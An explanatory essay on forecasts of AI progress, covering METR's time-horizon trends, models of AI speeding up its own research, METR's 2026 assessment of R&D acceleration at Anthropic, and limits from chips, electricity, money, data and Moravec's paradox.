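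Claude Mythos Preview then reached the four-hour mark in the spring of 2026, only a few months later than the scenario predicted. But the scenario's curve kept getting steeper, and according to Naam it predicted that AI would complete tasks several months long by November 2026. The best measured models had reached tasks one working week long, with a 50% success rate. So far, steady exponential growth with a short doubling time has predicted time horizons better than a shrinking doubling time.

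The *AI 2027* scenario may have underestimated how much AI would speed up research. METR's November estimate is that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as before, which Mowshowitz thinks is several months ahead of the scenario. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### What forecasters expect now

The table is a simple extrapolation from a time horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, and it shows how much the results depend on the doubling time. It counts a working month as 170 hours and a working year as 2,000.

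| Length of task at 50% success | If the doubling time is 3.6 months | If it returns to 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| One working year | mid-2028 | early 2030 |

In March 2025 METR predicted that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years. Even in the slower column, AI is now projected to reach month-long tasks two years before that deadline, at least for tasks with checkable results.

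Expectations for AI as a whole vary more. In spring 2026 Todd thought existing trends would probably lead to something like artificial general intelligence and an intelligence explosion in three to four years, or in one to two if progress accelerated. Mowshowitz wrote in November that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Rodriguez reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic persuaded some experts to expect it sooner. Naam draws the opposite conclusion from the companies' internal data and thinks the forecasts of imminent superintelligence rely on benchmarks that greatly overstate what AI can do at work.

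## Whether AI speeds up AI research

Forecasters who expect superintelligence within a year or two and those who expect it much later disagree mainly about what is happening inside AI companies. If AI has already begun to speed up its own development there, public trends will make powerful AI look further away than it is. This feedback loop could slow or stop if improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, or if research depends on something AI cannot supply, such as chips to run experiments on.

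### Harder problems against better researchers

The model in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reduces the first problem to one number, $r$, which is how many times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software is twice as good if it gets the same results from half the computation, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

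Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time quality doubles, research goes twice as fast, but the next doubling takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much work as the last one did. It therefore takes

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r-1}$$

times as long. At $r = 1.2$ each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. At $r = 0.7$ it takes about 1.35 times as long, so progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting better. The last column of this table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

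| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | about 27 years |
| 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | about 3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | about 20 months |

Lifland's condition for acceleration is that the productivity of AI researchers must more than double whenever total research doubles, which is the same as $r > 1$. Davidson guessed in 2022 that their productivity would quadruple, which means $r = 2$. The threshold of $r = 1$ assumes a fixed supply of chips. If the supply also grows, software can keep improving exponentially even when $r$ is below one.

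Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from past progress that the feedback could outweigh diminishing returns. Davidson's later central estimate of $r$ is about 1.2, in a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and he gives progress about a 60% chance of accelerating at first. The range is wide because estimating $r$ requires measuring both research input and the resulting improvement, and nobody has good records of either. Companies also hired researchers and bought chips at the same time, so it is hard to tell which produced the gains. Estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models are all consistent with values of $r$ above or below one.

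Research gets harder in nearly every field, but that doesn't settle whether AI research could keep speeding itself up. Sceptics often cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed that keeping Moore's law going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But chip density doubled about 20 times over that period while research effort doubled only about four times, which puts $r$ at around 5. That probably overstates the return on research, since chipmakers also spent enormous sums on factories. For the American economy as a whole, by contrast, the paper's figures imply an $r$ of about 0.3.

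### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The second problem is the bottleneck. Suppose AI cannot speed up a fifth of the work and does the rest ten times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the whole goes

$$\frac{1}{0.2 + 0.8/10} \approx 3.6$$

times as fast, and no AI, however quick, could push it beyond five. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* presses this objection against the fast forecasts, while praising *AI 2027* as the best-researched argument for them.

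Experiments are the most likely candidate for the fifth that is hard to speed up. Researchers usually can't tell from theory whether an idea will work, so they have to train a model to test it, which takes chips and time. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here means how easily more or better thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. The table assumes that thinking and experiments are equally important and that the supply of chips for experiments stays fixed.

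| Amount of research labour | Speed of research if the elasticity is 1 | Speed of research if the elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 1 |
| 4 times | 2 | 1.6 |
| 10 times | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 2 |
| Unlimited | unlimited | 2 |

The columns stay close together at first, so a company that has just begun to benefit from AI can't easily tell which one describes it. Researchers have tried to infer the elasticity from how AI companies divide their budgets between staff and chips. Their estimates range from easy substitution between the two to almost none, depending on whether they assume that useful experiments have to grow along with the frontier models. Some improvements that work on small models do nothing for large ones. If most ideas are like that, even a thousand brilliant researchers will spend much of their time waiting to use the same data centre.

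Eth and Davidson accept that compute and training time are obstacles, but they think researchers can work around them. Researchers can learn from smaller experiments and choose them better. Some improvements, such as better tools for an existing model, need no new training run. Software that halves the computation a training run needs can also halve the wait, provided the company doesn't use the saved computation to train a bigger model, as companies have usually wanted to do.

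### Developers who thought AI made them faster

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are unreliable, as METR's experiment in the first half of 2025 showed. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%, but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

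The AI tools of early 2025 are now badly out of date, so METR began a second experiment that August with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. AI could have had no effect on either group, since the margins of error ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

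The bigger problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take AI two hours but take him twenty. Another finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

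These problems mostly removed the tasks where AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one, but it could not say by how much. The experiment failed because developers would not give up AI, which may be a sign that it helps them, though developers in the first experiment were also keen on AI when it slowed them down.

In early 2026, METR (2026) returned to self-reports, surveying 349 technical workers. It asked about speed and value separately, since someone may use AI to build a dashboard in an hour that they would not otherwise have bothered to build. The median worker reported doing tasks three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Respondents put the gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, about when the first experiment was measuring a slowdown. METR's own staff, who knew about that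 experiment, gave lower answers than any other group. METR also checked public work by two of the seven people who claimed the most extreme gains and concluded that both were exaggerating.

### What the companies count

Most other measures from AI companies count activity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the amount of code contributed per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its earlier level, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise, line for line, as the old, coding agents alone must still have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic achieves. Others at METR disagree with him.

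The code figure is no longer a credible measure of research. In its October securities filing, Anthropic reported that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Research plainly did not speed up fivefold between spring and summer. When code costs almost nothing, people produce much more of it, including code that nobody would have paid an engineer to write.

Anthropic's informal staff polls raise the same doubt as METR's survey. After staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview, Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined the claim in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Taken literally, the figure would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to lose its AI and have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought this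 very unlikely. The Indian Express reports that by October the average answer had reached about 12 times for the best internal model, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered with little thought and one person's speed-up is not the company's. If everyone codes faster but waits just as long for a training run, the company speeds up much less than its employees feel they do.

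Anthropic also estimated, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Claude models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates that Claude will lead most of the research by mid-2027 and perhaps nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation seems fragile, since companies presumably hand over the easiest work first. Even if AI did its 26% instantly, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast unless AI also helped people with the other 74%.

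Evidence from the other leading companies is thinner. AI generates about half of the new code at Google, according to its parent company, Alphabet. OpenAI is working toward having, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment, and has reported "strong progress". Neither statement measures the overall pace of research. The data Naam uses from inside both companies suggest that agents still handle much shorter tasks in ordinary research work than on benchmarks.

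### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient the company's algorithms had become, training compute, headcount, spending on agents and internal forecasts. They also interviewed about fifteen employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld data it considered too sensitive.

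METR's main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7, and the figure rose when METR added unreleased Anthropic models.

A confidence interval allows for noise in the scores but not for every choice the analyst makes. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Rodriguez reports that almost every version gave a result of around two. Drawing also on evidence it could not publish, METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

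This judgment covers well-specified tasks, which a computer can usually grade, and METR does not know how far it extends to messier work. The index could also miss progress. Rodriguez notes that improvement on mathematics benchmarks has barely sped up, even as AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

METR is confident that Anthropic's speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current speed-up, but calls this estimate very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. AI still helps mainly as an assistant and cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. One researcher described finding promising directions because people can give Claude ten ideas and see which ones work.

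Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including nearly all the reasoning behind the 80%. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details of what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. That is a good reason if METR is right about the danger. But a company that only wanted to protect its secrets before a stock-market listing would give the same reason, and McCandlish also mentions commercial sensitivity.

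METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed all of this, and also that it might lose future access if it criticised a company's redactions.

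### Other explanations for the steeper line

The philosopher Toby Ord accepts the scores but interprets them differently. Claude Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump. Rodriguez reports that once Ord allows for that jump, the remaining progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the online commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in a similar way and found that a jump at Mythos plus a slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one also fit the data well. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that METR relied mainly on other evidence. That is true, but nobody outside the two organisations, including Ord, can see that evidence.

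METR itself got a figure of 1.4 by a different method, which included models from all developers. It offers two explanations. Anthropic's early scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case some of the later rise is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case the comparison understates Anthropic's progress. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced by it after testing it against public data.

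A more awkward objection comes from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024. Nostalgebraist points out that the frontier's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic showed no such change that year. The public index shows Anthropic's trend roughly doubling in steepness in late 2025, even without any secret models. So each company sped up about twofold, once, at different times. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents in 2024 were not good enough. Perhaps large-scale training in reasoning simply gave Anthropic the same benefit about a year later.

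Rodriguez, summarising METR's case, argues that a hiring spree or a single breakthrough might have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. This doesn't really answer nostalgebraist, because OpenAI's faster pace lasted as well, and a new training method can speed up progress for years. A better reply is that Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before its progress sped up, while October 2025 is about when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But Anthropic may have scaled up its reasoning training only later in 2025, and METR agrees that causes other than AI probably mattered a lot at the start.

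Public evidence suggests that Anthropic is very likely improving its models faster than it was in 2024 and 2025, by a factor that could be as low as 1.4. METR's informed judgment is that AI causes most of this speedup, and outsiders have to decide how much to trust that judgment. It is plausible, because AI's share of the research has grown. AI does a quarter of the work and helps with much of the rest, so it would be odd if it had made no difference.

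### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic has tied safety measures to the exact figure. The July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, is a plausible cause. By then Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens within its AI development.

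Anthropic and METR had disagreed about such claims before. After reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's case, partly because Anthropic relied on a small staff survey and neglected the possibility that research might speed up a great deal before AI could fully automate it.

Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR got 1.97 when it worked through one of the main indicators in the private report.

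METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Although the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial in itself, a company that publishes "less than two" when its own numbers come as close as 1.97 is giving itself the benefit of the doubt, and the public had no way to know this.

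In early November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Later that month, Rodriguez reports, the company stated in a new filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expects from its next models. It says it is evaluating the implications but has not announced what will follow. McCandlish had promised a report with the company's analysis and new security and safety measures.

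### Whether the speed-up will feed itself

Doubling the overall pace of progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Better models come partly from better software and partly from more training compute, and Anthropic's compute did not start growing faster. If software normally supplies half of all progress, it has to improve three times as fast for the total to double, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If it normally supplies two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

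Software progress in turn needs both researchers and experiments. With an elasticity of 1 and equal weights, as in the middle column of the table on experiments, research labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up. Cotra allows for software progress to become two to three times as fast, which would take four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to hold the new pace. She estimates that roughly ten times as much labour is needed, but stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

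She notes that this is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report. The match is weak support because little thought went into the polls. If Ord's figure of 1.4 is right and software accounts for half of progress, software needs to improve only 1.8 times as fast and labour needs to rise only a little over threefold. These numbers fit much better with what technical workers say about AI's value to them.

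Cotra's reasoning also somewhat weakens the case that experiments are a hard limit. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of labour could more than double the rate of software progress. So if METR is right about both the size of the acceleration and its cause, experiments must constrain Anthropic less than those values imply. Anyone who still believes in the hard limit has to argue that the acceleration is smaller than METR thinks, or that something other than AI produced much of it, as in Nostalgebraist's explanation.

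METR found no significant limits on algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. Anthropic removed that analysis from the public version. Rodriguez reports that METR cannot rule out much faster progress within six months. Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Greenblatt, who had expected a much smaller speed-up in 2026, says METR's findings make him think superintelligence within one to two years is considerably more likely. Shlegeris thinks there is about a one in three chance that AI companies build it within the next year.

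Those forecasts require more than a doubled pace. A company whose research has an $r$ below one can still speed up while it automates more of its work, because each newly automated share adds speed. Once AI does all the work, those gains end, and with a fixed supply of chips each improvement would take longer than the last. The measurements so far come from the period of partial automation, when an $r$ below one looks the same as an $r$ above one. A better test will be whether Anthropic's line keeps getting steeper in 2027. If it stays straight while AI's share of the research rises from a quarter to a half or more, the most likely explanation will be that the problems are getting harder and offsetting the extra help.

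## Whether chips, electricity and money set a limit

For over a decade, AI companies have used far more compute each year than the year before. METR found that faster growth in compute did not cause the recent speed-up at Anthropic, but compute was still growing quickly at the time. Nobody has yet seen how fast frontier models would improve without rapid growth in compute.

According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, mainly because developers built larger supercomputers. The table gives recent figures for the main inputs. Fitzgerald added up four companies' spending plans in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), and Ostrovsky estimated the demand for power in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026).

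| Input | Latest level | Growth | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips worldwide | equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025 | capacity added each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year | Epoch AI |
| Largest known training run | about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025 | frontier language models' training compute has grown about 5 times a year since 2020 | Epoch AI |
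| Power for AI data centres | tens of gigawatts, similar to New York State's peak demand | roughly doubles every year | Ostrovsky |
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion planned for 2026 | third quarter up 84% on a year earlier | Fitzgerald |

There is little public data on the training compute of the leading companies' models since early 2025, so the fivefold trend may not have held. New capacity is also growing more slowly than it did in 2023, when it rose about sixfold.

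For now, the leading AI companies can outgrow the supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will use about 80% of it within five years. If the world's total grows only 2.5 times a year, they will reach 80% in about three years. After that, their compute can grow little faster than the world's total.

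### Quadrupling compute on a doubling budget

Suppose a company wants to quadruple the compute in its largest training run every year, but can only double what it pays for the chips. The other factor of two has to come from better chips and longer runs. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. Each year the run must therefore become longer by a factor of

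$$\frac{4}{2 \times 1.49} \approx 1.34.$$

A run that takes three months at first would take four months after one year and almost ten months after four years. Very long runs make little sense, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods may finish first. The table shows how long the company could continue if it limited each run to six or twelve months. The table's first and last rows use the two ends of Epoch AI's margin of error.

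| Yearly gain in performance per dollar | Yearly growth in run length | Years until a 3-month run takes 6 months | Years until it takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 1.47 times | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 49% | 1.34 times | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 66% | 1.20 times | 3.7 | 7.4 |

If the whole industry doubled its investment every year, money would probably run out before chips or electricity. Total AI investment is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. Three years of doubling would raise it to about 8% of today's output, and 4.7 years would raise it to about a quarter.

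A single company could continue for longer by shifting chips from its experiments to its final training run. At the three companies for which Ostrovsky gives figures, the final training run used less than a quarter of the compute for research and development. But this shift would leave fewer chips for finding better methods, and the company could make it only once.

### Chips and memory

Nearly all advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, which makes most of them in Taiwan. It depends on three suppliers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuits. Memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026).

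Epoch AI found that the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins memory to processor) in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. AI companies can still outbid phone makers for processors, but they already have almost all the memory and packaging, so suppliers have to build more factories. Wiblin reports that the number of chip-printing machines is growing by only about 20% a year. Once AI takes most of what those machines can produce, further growth will have to come mainly from better designs.

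Chips are already scarce. Wiblin notes that the price of renting an H100, a 2022 chip, rose 50% between December 2025 and July 2026, although old chips normally get cheaper. But supply is still expanding. TSMC is building factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany, and the computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

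Developers have made chips faster partly by using less precise numbers, but they have little room to go further. Halving the precision of the numbers in a calculation roughly doubles a chip's speed, and developers have already gone from 32 bits per number to eight or four.

### Electricity and places to build

If the present trend continues, American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by 2030, nearly as much as all of American industry used on average in 2025. The International Energy Agency expects much slower growth. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) gives the agency's main projection, in which AI-focused data centres worldwide use 465 terawatt-hours in 2030, three times as much as in 2025, or about 25% more each year.

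Leading chips do about 40% more calculation per unit of energy each year. If electricity use grows 25% a year, as in one forecast, computing capacity can grow only by a factor of about 1.75 a year (1.25 × 1.4), well below today's rate. If electricity use doubles every year, as in the other, capacity can grow by a factor of 2.8. The IEA's projection implies a sharp slowdown, though some critics consider the agency too conservative about AI.

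The immediate problem is connecting data centres to the grid. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald. Companies have responded by generating their own power, usually from natural gas. xAI used gas turbines to start a 140-megawatt data centre in 122 days. Because electricity costs little compared with chips, companies can afford a high price for it.

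Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably generate enough electricity. The American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres used less power at peak times, reducing their annual consumption by 0.25%. That would be technically difficult, or data centres would already be doing it.

Power may limit single sites sooner. The largest American power plant produces about 7 gigawatts, while training a frontier model could take 10 gigawatts by 2030. Companies could instead spread a training run over several data centres connected by fibre-optic cable.

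Local opposition can make sites and power harder to get. Data centres use over a fifth of Ireland's electricity and more than a quarter of Virginia's, so their harms fall on relatively few communities. In Memphis, nitrogen dioxide levels rose sharply near xAI's data centre after the company installed gas turbines. Wholesale electricity prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in early 2026 than a year before, and an independent monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centres. Other analysts blame poor forecasting by the grid operator.

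Opponents can ask officials to refuse planning or air-quality permits, which threatens on-site gas power in particular. So far, opposition seems to delay and move projects more than it reduces the total amount built. In August 2025, for example, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data centre that would have used city water. The developer redesigned it to use less water and continued the project outside the city. Companies also build in many places at once, so one refusal blocks only part of their planned capacity. A ban across a whole state or grid would be much harder to avoid.

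### Training data

Frontier models already learn from a significant share of the text on the internet. When developers quadruple compute, they usually double both the size of the model and the amount of text it trains on. A company that quadruples compute every year would reach the limit of suitable text in two years if it already uses a quarter of it, and in a little over three years if it uses a tenth.

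Developers can partly replace human text with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems. Companies also use existing models to generate text and pay experts to write examples. A shortage of training data is most likely in work such as management or negotiation, where people write down little of what they know and a computer can't check the result.

### How long investors will pay

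Epoch AI calculates that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70% a year between 2023 and early 2026, while their operating cash flow grew 23% a year. If those trends continue, spending would exceed operating cash flow in about the third quarter of 2026. Over its latest 12 months, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in, according to AktienCheck's *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* (2026).

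All five companies remain profitable, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over several years. But companies that spend more cash than they bring in have to use savings, borrow or sell shares. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that the five issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. It also cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending by the largest cloud companies could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027. Even that would be well short of double the 2026 figure. Investors have become more nervous, and Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% the day after it published its third-quarter results.

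Lenders are still willing to finance frontier companies. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, including $34.5 billion for chips. Broadcom, which profits from those chips, guaranteed $30 billion of the chip loans. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt but wanted 8.5% on the rest, which would also be repaid last.

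Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for now, but guarantees like Broadcom's for Anthropic's debt concentrate the risk. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom could lose sales and have to repay Anthropic's lenders at the same time.

Customers eventually have to pay for this investment. Wiblin estimated in July that investing $600 billion a year requires about $600 billion in annual revenue to earn a good return. He expected annualized revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic to exceed $200 billion by the end of 2026. If they keep growing at recent rates, they could reach $600 billion within a few years. But investors can change their minds in weeks, so a disappointing year could cut off new funding much faster than a shortage of chips or power could.

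### What slower growth would do to the pace

Epoch AI sees no reason to expect progress to hit a "wall" in 2029 even if compute growth slows, since companies could still train new models on the chips they have and replace old chips with better ones.

How much progress would slow depends on how much of it comes from compute. Suppose half comes from compute and half from better software. If compute doubles each year instead of quadrupling, it contributes half as much, because quadrupling is two doublings. Progress falls to 0.5 + 0.25 = 75% of its old rate, so the ECI would rise by about 10.5 points a year instead of 14. Software would have to improve 1.5 times as fast to make up the difference, or twice as fast if compute stopped growing.

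People who expect shortages of chips, electricity or money to slow AI within a few years doubt that more efficient software can make up for them. A shortage of chips for experiments could also slow software progress, though how much is still disputed. Efficiency gains have not reduced the demand for compute so far, because companies have used the savings to build larger models.

The opposite view is that efficiency will replace growth in inputs. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. China is a test of how well developers can manage with fewer chips. Epoch AI's estimates imply that it has roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute, a gap equal to about two and a half years of growth at recent rates. Yet ChinaTalk puts Chinese AI only six or seven months behind the frontier. Companies at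 the frontier may not manage as well with fewer chips, because they have nobody ahead of them to copy.

Anthropic provides stronger evidence. By Cotra's arithmetic, its software may be improving three times as fast as before, which would more than offset even a complete stop in compute growth. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at the time. That spending gave its researchers more chips for experiments. If AI can do most AI research before money or chips run short, slower compute growth may matter little. If the shortage comes first, researchers will be able to run fewer experiments to find the efficiency gains they need.

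## Whether abilities that took longer to evolve are harder to build

Chips and money limit how much computation AI companies can use. Several people have looked to biology to estimate how much the companies will need, since evolution has produced general intelligence at least once.

The best-known argument that older abilities are harder to build comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers fairly easily, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. This is called Moravec's paradox. He argued that it arises because evolution has refined the parts of the brain used for seeing and moving for about a billion years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He calls reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought" in a passage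 quoted in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*.

On this view, walking feels easier than algebra because our ancestors had much longer to become good at walking. Kurzweil took the same history as evidence that progress speeds up. Moravec's explanation instead suggests that machines master reasoning before perception and movement.

### How well the record fits

The dates in this table are rough, and the age of language is especially uncertain.

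| Ability | How long ago it arose | When machines became good at it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects by sight | about 500 million years | early 2010s |
| Handling objects with fingers | tens of millions of years | not yet, for general housework |
| Holding a conversation | probably 100,000 years or more | early 2020s |
| Proving difficult theorems | over 2,000 years | mid-2020s |
| Playing chess | about 1,500 years | 1990s |

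AI now solves problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, while robots still lag behind people at household chores, which fits Moravec's prediction well. But object recognition doesn't fit. Vision is far older than language, yet computers became good at recognising objects about a decade before they could hold a conversation. How long ago an ability evolved also can't explain why success at proving theorems came some 30 years after success at chess.

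Researchers cited computer vision as a standard example of the paradox until deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, caused a breakthrough in 2012 and 2013. Vision had taken half a billion years to evolve, which made it look harder to build than it was. Narayanan points out that scientists had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared, but nobody had yet thought of running neural networks on graphics chips.

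### Narayanan's doubts

Narayanan argued in January 2026 that nobody has ever tested the paradox, and that it seems true because of the tasks AI researchers choose to discuss. Plenty of tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright a picture is or playing noughts and crosses. Others seem to be hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or stock prices. Researchers pay little attention to either group, because the easy tasks are dull and nobody makes progress on the hard ones.

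Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for AI. Across all 400, a task's difficulty for people doesn't predict its difficulty for AI. But leaving out the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both would make the paradox appear to hold without exception, because every remaining task that people find easy is hard for AI, and vice versa.

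This seems a good argument against using the paradox to predict which ability AI will gain next. It does not refute the more modest claim that how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine.

Narayanan also doubts that reasoning is a separate skill that is easy for machines. Moravec had in mind programs like STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks by manipulating symbols. Such programs worked when someone could give them all the rules, but failed in messier situations. Reasoning about the real world takes common sense, which Moravec's followers themselves list as hard for machines. Narayanan suspects that nobody can learn abstract reasoning without the older abilities it depends on.

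This last suspicion has become less convincing because frontier models picked up a good deal of common sense from text without having a body. His distinction between closed problems, which have fixed rules, and open-ended ones has held up better. AI now proves difficult theorems, but it judged the evidence badly in his collaborators' 2026 tests of open-ended research.

### Checking, data and practice

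Narayanan suggests that the ease of checking answers matters more than evolutionary history. When a chess program finishes a game, the result is clear at once, but nobody could quickly and accurately grade millions of legal arguments. Missing knowledge can also be a limit. Neither a medical AI nor a doctor can reason their way to facts about the body that no one has discovered.

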